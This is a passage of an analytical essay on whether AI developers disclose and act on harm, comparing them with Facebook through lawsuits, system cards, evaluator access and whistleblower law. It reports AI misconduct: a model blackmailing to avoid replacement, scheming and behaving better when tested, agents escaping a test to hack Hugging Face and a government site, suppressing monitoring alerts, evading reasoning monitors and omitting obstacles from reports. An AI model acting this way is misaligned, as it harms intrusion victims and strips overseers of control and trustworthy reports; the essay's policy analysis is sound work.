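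OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing in the Raine case that any harm resulted at least partly from the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). The chatbot had periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A jury may have to weigh these facts along with everything else in a suicidal person's life.

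The plaintiffs have chat logs, which record what the user wrote and what the chatbot answered, minute by minute. Families suing Instagram lacked such a record and had to infer what the feed had displayed. But chat logs can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

Some newer cases concern protections that OpenAI had already added. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His parents claim that 23 days before his death, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and that nobody warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The controls are optional, and their alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts to their child's.

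Other suits involve violence against third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. A federal judge has let that case proceed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Victims' families and survivors have also sued over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a Florida court on 25 November 2026 to dismiss the amended claims as having no basis in established law.

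States have also sued OpenAI, with arguments borrowed from the cases against Meta. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general filed separate but largely identical complaints on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is deception. The states claim that OpenAI advertised its products as safe while whistleblowers and its own staff were pointing out the dangers. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent, and accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

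Oregon followed on 17 November with a lawsuit against OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, a figure based on how many children in the state use or could use ChatGPT. The complaint quotes Altman's remark that people "rely on ChatGPT too much", according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), a commentary critical of the suit. The complaint also relies on the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding that a quarter of the prompts needing a crisis response produced no referral. OpenAI said it would keep working with experts on safeguards and that it supports rules for the entire industry rather than for one company.

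Oregon also cites the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It claims that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence, that reviewers recommended telling the Canadian police, and that the company's leaders refused. OpenAI has said that it banned the account and that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral at the time, a credible and imminent plan to hurt people. A lower threshold would also send the police to many users who were writing fiction or venting. The outcome may depend on what the reviewers wrote to their managers, which the plaintiffs can request in discovery.

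## Whether AI developers publish unwelcome findings

Almost everything the public knows about Facebook's research on harm came from leaks and lawsuits. AI developers volunteer much more. They regularly report that a new model can help with cyberattacks or deceives its testers. A rough equivalent would have been Facebook publishing its misinformation experiments with each change to the feed. But AI developers largely choose what to test and what to publish, and they are less open about how their products affect people's jobs and habits.

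### What system cards report, and who checks them

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It describes tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and for misbehaviour. The developer's staff choose most of the tests and write up the results, and outside testers sometimes get early access to the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reports outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

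The cards do contain embarrassing results. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that, in a fictional scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

Developers also publish alignment research, which studies whether models do what their makers intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, tested whether models would deliberately withhold or distort relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that its o3 model did so in 13 per cent of tests, and that extra training cut this to 0.4 per cent. A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their safety tests on each other's models, an exchange that seems unlikely between Facebook and TikTok in 2019.

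The true rate of misbehaviour may be higher than 0.4 per cent, because OpenAI warned that models may behave better when they recognise a test. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests would then show misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of cases. A reader of the system card can't detect this error, but someone with access to records of the model's real work might.

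METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has had unusually good access, though on varying terms. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a version without safeguards and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary, and METR (2026) disclosed this at the top.

Anthropic has let METR see evidence that is not in its published reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists this evidence, which includes five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none of a comparable report by OpenAI.

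Some developers do much worse on safety overall than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest grade, partly for relatively strong transparency, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and transparency was only one part of the grade.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

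Tom Cunningham, the economist who led the 2024 study of how platforms rank posts, later worked on OpenAI's economic research team, which he left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

WIRED made the message public that December. Futurism's *Closed Book* reports that WIRED's four sources claimed OpenAI had become "guarded" about publishing evidence that AI could hurt the economy, for instance by replacing workers. They said at least two people had left the team over the issue. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's relations with governments. At Facebook, the policy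 department had a similar say over changes to the feed. Under Chatterji, the OpenAI team announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham in a memo to staff, arguing that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but that a company that releases AI must also build solutions to the problems it finds. OpenAI told WIRED that the team does rigorous work on AI's effects, including disruption. None of these accounts identifies a finished study that OpenAI withheld, so the claim at this stage concerned the team's general direction.

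The New York Times was more specific in April 2026. According to Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on the article, several anonymous sources told the reporter Jasmine Sun that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

- the environmental effects of AI
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- the gap between urban and rural users
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

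Lehane replied on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." That is a reasonable objection to forecasting the economy decades ahead, but a weak one to counting how many users live in rural areas. OpenAI had already published a study of ChatGPT's users in September 2025, which found that the gender gap had largely closed, so it evidently didn't consider the subject too theoretical then.

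Sun's sources described a different rule, under which OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution. If they are right, this is suppression by the definition used here, because the company holds back findings for what they show. Findings about job losses could be held back for a very long time, since there is no agreed solution to mass unemployment. Saunders goes further and infers that OpenAI had produced economic forecasts and hidden them, but the reported wording, "killed or sidelined", doesn't establish that. As with Meta's Project Mercury, the company gives a methodological reason and its critics suspect a motive, but here there are no internal documents to check either explanation against.

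### Google and Anthropic

Google had a dispute of this kind in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had co-written a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She says Google fired her after she objected. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. The paper appeared the following year.

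Anthropic has published several results that reflect badly on its own product. One is its January 2026 study of conversations that could distort users' judgement. Another, which Saunders mentions, is an experiment in which junior engineers who used Claude to write code finished not much faster than others and understood the work less well. He also points out that candour is part of Anthropic's brand, and that an internal survey of its employees reached the public in April 2026 only through a leak. A commercial motive for publishing bad news doesn't make the news less useful, but that motive could disappear if customers stopped rewarding candour.

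### Disclosing what AI agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped from a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to its later technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

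In late August, OpenAI published that technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published the results of an outside investigation. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. No social media company let outsiders examine a failure of this size within weeks of it happening.

The investigation had limits. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside researchers spent six days on site. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's research vice-president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders away from the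 company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, argued that METR needed more access.

OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, one of a series of incidents revealed after the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported incidents that two of its outside testing partners had found.

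An intrusion into a government system is in some ways a harder test of a company's openness than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI couldn't keep that attack secret because Hugging Face had already disclosed it, but when the victim hasn't noticed an intrusion, the developer may be the only one who knows. The developer may have good reasons to delay a public announcement, such as finding out what the agents did or giving the owner time to fix the weakness. Those reasons don't justify delaying a private warning to the owner, who can't protect anyone's records until it knows about the intrusion.

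On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reports. Two months later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and alleges in the complaint that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out over something every major developer faces. No court has tested the allegations.

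Months before July, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. OpenAI said it took all such concerns seriously but needed to move faster on security. If the account is accurate, OpenAI failed to act on internal warnings, as Facebook had, though its reason was a release date rather than an engagement target.

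### What protects employees who speak up

Until 2024, OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left without signing, and the terms became public in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman later confirmed OpenAI had removed the clauses. He said the company wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*.

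California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI employees legal protection. A developer may not punish or silence them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection has two big gaps:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An economist who thinks the company is hiding a study of unemployment gets nothing from it.
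- The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Chatbot dependence would rarely qualify.

Talking to an outside evaluator isn't on the list of protected disclosures either. This became important in October 2026, just after OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that managers told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

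All three deny leaking secrets and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company is entitled to protect its designs, but the firings may well discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even if OpenAI had a good reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to do so.

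Federal law offers little whistleblower protection specific to AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would ban retaliation against employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to remove these protections.

Anyone with a professional connection to an AI developer can report breaches of the EU's AI Act to the EU's AI Office through an anonymous online channel that opened in November 2025. The EU's general whistleblower rules also protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 has no equivalent protection. A researcher in San Francisco could also use the European channel, but European employment protection may not cover her if she loses her job.

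### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Altman said OpenAI would match this and give them "employee-like access". Employees would then have less need to leak, because the evaluators could already see the evidence.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

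OpenAI first ran a three-week pilot in which one employee each from METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in its system for monitoring agents. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms in the table come from Reuters and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article that quotes the announcements.

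| Evaluator | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
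| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Many of the most revealing documents in the Meta cases were internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and that the industry has no standards for such work yet. The terms do include some real protection. OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable,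 and Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Anthropic doesn't let METR see legally privileged material, so METR might miss any awkward analysis that went through the company's lawyers. The auditor in Meta's settlement has the same restriction.

Even so, outside access has grown a lot in two years. In May 2024 an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, complained in a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that each developer could decide whether to let the group test its models. By October 2026 SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report. The developer still decided whether to grant access, though, and SecureBio needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

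### Which findings are most likely to stay hidden

SB 53 makes part of the system card a legal requirement. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but those reports are confidential. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack counts as a critical safety incident, because most of the law's categories require injury or death. Bonta sued under consumer protection and public nuisance law.

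The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Most of the detail goes to the regulator rather than the public. Cooperation with evaluators, OpenAI's framework for disclosing incidents and nearly all research on how AI affects people remain voluntary. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, is also voluntary.

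Developers have the most reason to publish findings about dangerous abilities. The law requires some disclosure, and a warning that a model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws also advertises the model to security companies.

Reports of misbehaviour have no such benefit, and they can now be used in lawsuits against the developer. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That gives developers the same reason to publish less that Zuckerberg raised in his September 2021 email.

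Findings about persuasion are more at risk of going unpublished. OpenAI's safety framework originally tracked persuasion as one of four dangers, but in April 2025 the company removed it and said it would address the problem through its usage rules. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice still have to assess harmful manipulation and report the results to the AI Office.

No comparable law makes developers study AI's effects on jobs or users' dependence on it, and commercial pressure is strongest on these topics. A finding that AI replaces junior staff invites taxes and regulation, and a finding that heavy users become lonelier suggests that the company should want people to use its product less. Summarizing CNBC's reporting in *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, Eberly notes that developers study how their models behave but publish much less about how those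 models affect people. OpenAI's study with MIT, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, is an exception.

I worry more about dependence than about jobs, because economists can study jobs without a developer's help, using payroll records and employer surveys. To find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent, researchers would need to know what it said to each person over several months, and the company holds nearly all of those conversations.

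## Which parts of the precedent carry over to AI developers

Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in an essay that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She recalls that Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. Facebook later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had advertised as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig expects similar pressure on OpenAI's rules for ads, since depending on ad income would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules".

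Her argument is about ads and promises. Applied to research on harm, the comparison becomes a longer argument:

1. Platforms' own staff found harms that managers could have reduced.
2. When the remedy would have cost engagement or growth, managers usually delayed it, weakened it or turned it down.
3. They did so because the company would have paid for the remedy, while users and strangers bore most of the harm.
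4. AI developers are in the same position.
5. So AI developers will also tend to delay, weaken or turn down costly remedies.

The platform record supports the first claim well for ranking and teenage safety, but less well for Myanmar, where Facebook had hardly any proposed remedies to reject. The third claim leaves out other motives, such as fear of Republican politicians. The argument can still hold with both corrections, but it would be weakened more if Facebook's refusals were unusual or if AI developers have different incentives.

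Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that his company behaves differently, although he wasn't answering the comparison with Facebook. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who had listed ways in which Anthropic acts like any company in a race, including its huge contracts for computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, Amodei replied that Anthropic had made costly choices, such as supporting California's SB 53, filtering biology questions very strictly, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* accepts that these choices were costly, but adds that other considerations had forced several of them.

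Facebook could also have made such a list, starting with the hours of use it gave up by showing fewer viral videos. A list of sacrifices isn't conclusive, because each company would choose what to include.

### Is Facebook's record a fair sample?

Most of the evidence about platforms comes from Meta, which seems to have done more research on harm than its peers. A company that did less research would have had fewer documents to leak. Vanian (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, reports that Facebook hired social scientists more than a decade ago, partly to show that it took the risks seriously.

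Routine fixes also cause no scandal, so outsiders are less likely to hear about them. In an invented example, a company's researchers find 100 harms, of which managers fix 80 and neglect 20. If 15 of the neglected harms and two of the fixed ones become public, outsiders see 17 cases, 88 per cent of which are failures, although the true failure rate is 20 per cent.

Lawsuits have since forced other companies to hand over documents. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* reports that TikTok and Snap were also defendants in Kaley's Los Angeles case. Inside Telecom's *Meta in Court Again. Is It the End of Its Digital Immunity?*, citing CNBC, reports that researchers at "both companies", apparently Meta and Google, had long warned about features such as infinite scroll and beauty filters. The allegations that TikTok's time limit was ineffective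 and that Snap ignored reports of sextortion describe similar behaviour, so Meta was probably not a rare exception.

Legal discovery reveals less about routine fixes, because plaintiffs' lawyers look for failures just as leakers do. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the harms they neglected. But the argument only requires that managers were less willing to adopt remedies that would hurt the business, and the leaked documents include remedies that would and remedies that wouldn't. Facebook removed the extra weight on angry reactions, which turned out not to reduce activity. It kept the old ranking of reshares for most subjects after Zuckerberg reportedly ruled out any material loss of MSI. Leakers may prefer stories in which a company put money before safety, so this comparison is only suggestive.

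The public record on AI developers is instead biased mostly in their favor, because they chose to publish much of it. Comparing Meta's leaked documents with OpenAI's own announcements will tend to make OpenAI look better than it is. An evaluator with access to a company's files could reduce this bias by picking findings at random and following each one to a decision. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic might be able to do this, as might the auditor in Meta's settlement.

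### Where the incentives differ

AI developers sell several different things, and the comparison with a social feed is much closer for some of them than for others.

| | Social media feed | Consumer chatbot | AI agents for businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What revenue depends on | Attention, through ads | Subscriptions and, at OpenAI, ads | How much work customers pay for |
| How visible the harm is | Low without surveys or experiments | Chat logs record each exchange, but not what would have happened otherwise | High once someone notices it |
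| Who suffers | Users and strangers | Mostly users | Customers and outside organisations |
| What a fix costs | Often a small, lasting loss of engagement | Some users find a safer model cold | Delayed releases and closer supervision |
| How fast rivals catch up | Months for a feature, much longer for a network of friends | Months | Months |
| What US law demands | Little until the recent lawsuits | Mostly general liability law, with many claims pending | In California, reports on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models |

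Anthropic's sources of revenue differ the most from Meta's. About 80 per cent of its revenue comes from businesses, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). Anthropic still gains when customers use more, since they generally pay for the amount of text its models process. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. But a finance director who gets that bill will act to reduce it, whereas a teenager who spends too long on Instagram gets no bill, and the advertisers who pay for her attention have no reason to complain.

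This protection is weaker for individuals. Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the registration document for its stock market listing, that people who use Claude on their own are a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they go on to recommend it at work. So even a company that sells mainly to businesses has a commercial reason to make its chatbot pleasant to talk to. Its business model may also change, as OpenAI's did when it introduced ads. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) notes that Anthropic, in the same document, described the effects of regular use on mental health and social behaviour as "not yet fully understood".

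Delay is usually the largest cost of a safety measure for an AI developer. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best commercial ones. Customers can also leave more easily than Facebook's could. A business can often send the same request to a different model, while a Facebook user who left in 2018 had to leave friends behind. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Business lost to rivals, as in the earlier two-company example, is therefore probably a bigger share of the cost for AI developers than it was for Facebook.

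One advantage of delaying a release is that the delay ends. If, to use invented numbers, a new model would raise a company's monthly revenue by 30 per cent, holding it back for two months would cost 60 per cent of one month's revenue, or 5 per cent of a year's. Project Daisy, Instagram's test of hidden like counts, reduced revenue by about 1 per cent, so it would have taken five years to cost as much. But a chief executive has to approve a delay only once, whereas managers would have had to accept Daisy's cost for as long as the change was in place, and each new growth target would have given someone a reason to reopen the question. This advantage disappears if the company permanently loses customers while it waits.

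The law has changed as well. When Facebook made most of the decisions described earlier, no jury had yet held a platform liable for its design. Two days after the Los Angeles verdict, Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reported that companies were under pressure to refocus their products on children's safety. Futurism reports that plaintiffs are now testing the same product-design argument against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. Section 230 may also protect these companies less, because a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model rather than from another user. AI developers therefore have more reason than Facebook had in 2018 to expect to pay for harm they neglect.

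### Slow harm and sudden harm

How quickly a harm appears affects the response at least as much as who is paying. When someone becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months, nobody can say which day the damage happened or how she would have felt without the chatbot, and the developer counts her daily visits as a success. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, server records show the date, and the victim has lawyers who can pursue a claim.

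Sudden harm is also more likely to hurt the developer. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier model could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each developer therefore has a stake in its rivals' safety, but it also has less reason to pay for its own, because its rivals would bear part of the damage from any incident it caused.

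Facebook responded to sudden harm much faster than to slow harm. It restored several emergency measures soon after the riot of 6 January 2021 and had dropped them by early April, whereas the change to angry reactions took 14 months. For an attack by an AI agent, the relevant precedent is a fast response followed by a gradual return to normal. Dependence and flattery look more like the cases in which a lawsuit came only years later. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update falls between the two, because flattery is a slow harm but the update drew ridicule within hours.

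Some sudden harms go unnoticed, and these put little more pressure on the developer than slow harms do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Presumably some of them didn't know about the activity until OpenAI told them.

### OpenAI's pause and the model it shelved

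OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 are the strongest evidence against applying the precedent unchanged. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

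In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI did this while competing with Anthropic for business customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the newsletter thezvi, judged Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next release. There is no published figure for the cost of the delay, but giving a rival nearly two months without a competing upgrade must have been expensive. None of the Facebook cases described earlier involved holding back a flagship product because of how it behaved.

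However, the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 would also have annoyed paying customers. A business that asks an agent to update a spreadsheet doesn't want it to open other files or hide what it failed to finish. The decision is good evidence that a developer will accept a delay to deal with faults that could hurt its customers. It is much weaker evidence of how a developer would handle faults that users enjoy, such as flattery. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders can't know whether it would have made the same choice otherwise.

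The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new model and a companion called Sol did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault.

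GPT-6.1 may have been far worse, in which case the delay achieved a lot, but outsiders can't tell without its scores on the same tests. The card also reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI volunteered both results, so it clearly knew about the problems. It released the model anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

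No one outside OpenAI has confirmed all the repairs to its own systems, either. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses during their pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October. The block on internet access has remained the default so far, but it is hard to predict whether it will last, because a model that learns to do research or write software may benefit from going online.

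### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic provides the best evidence on the other side. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger protection, once included an unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise.

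In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He called the change a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that one company's pause does little good if the others carry on.

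This resembles Zuckerberg's reported condition on reshares, in that each company would accept a safety measure only if it didn't lose too much by doing so. But Anthropic announced its condition publicly, and Kaplan's reason is better than any Facebook had. Leaving teenagers' existing Instagram accounts public made no one safer, whereas the world may end up less safe if a careful AI developer stops and a careless one takes the lead.

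Kaplan's reason is a problem because every developer can give it at the same time. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so a condition of this kind would allow all of them to continue, however dangerous the models had become. The race looks close. Yeni Şafak reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead in the market for long.

Anthropic has since kept to this position. In its S-1, filed on 26 October, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt them. In the newsletter's interpretation, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety" (*Anthropic's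 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Anthropic's defence, in a line from its filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), is that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company". Its legal structure does differ from Meta's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors. The seven founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power on ordinary shareholder votes, including those for the remaining directors.

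These arrangements let Anthropic's leaders turn down profitable but dangerous plans without being removed by investors. They don't require the leaders to do so, because directors with a duty to balance interests decide for themselves how to balance them. Zuckerberg has been similarly free from investors for years, and the outcome depended on what he wanted. According to the newsletter, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

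The change of policy and the shelved model are also different kinds of evidence, because Anthropic weakened a promise about what it would do in future, whereas OpenAI stopped training for a time. A company can pause without having promised to, as Anthropic's delay of Mythos suggests. Weakening the promise matters most when the danger is serious, the evidence is disputed and a rival is about to release something better, a situation neither company has yet faced in public.

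### Learning about harm and acting on it

Iterative deployment works only if the developer both learns about a harm and acts on it. Anthropic addresses both in its filing, warning that some of a model's abilities may be discovered only after release and that the company might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

The share of harms that a developer fixes is

share fixed = share found × share of those found that it fixes

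Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finds 60 per cent of the harms its model causes and fixes 30 per cent of those, or 18 per cent of all the harms. If better testing raises the share it finds to 90 per cent, it fixes 27 per cent of all the harms. If it finds no more than before but fixes 60 per cent of what it finds, it fixes 36 per cent. Facebook's researchers were often good at finding harms, and the company would have gained little from finding more that managers weren't willing to address.

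Releasing a model in stages mostly helps developers find harm. It can also make a fix cheaper, since a fault found among a thousand testers affects fewer people and contracts than one found among 800 million users. But a gradual release doesn't give managers a reason to accept a loss, and each stage brings in more customers who may object to a change, as GPT-4o users did when OpenAI removed the model.

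The reason to act therefore has to come from elsewhere, sometimes from customers, as it may have with GPT-6.1, or from a victim who can identify the attacker. For slow harms to users, it has mostly come from courts and the press.

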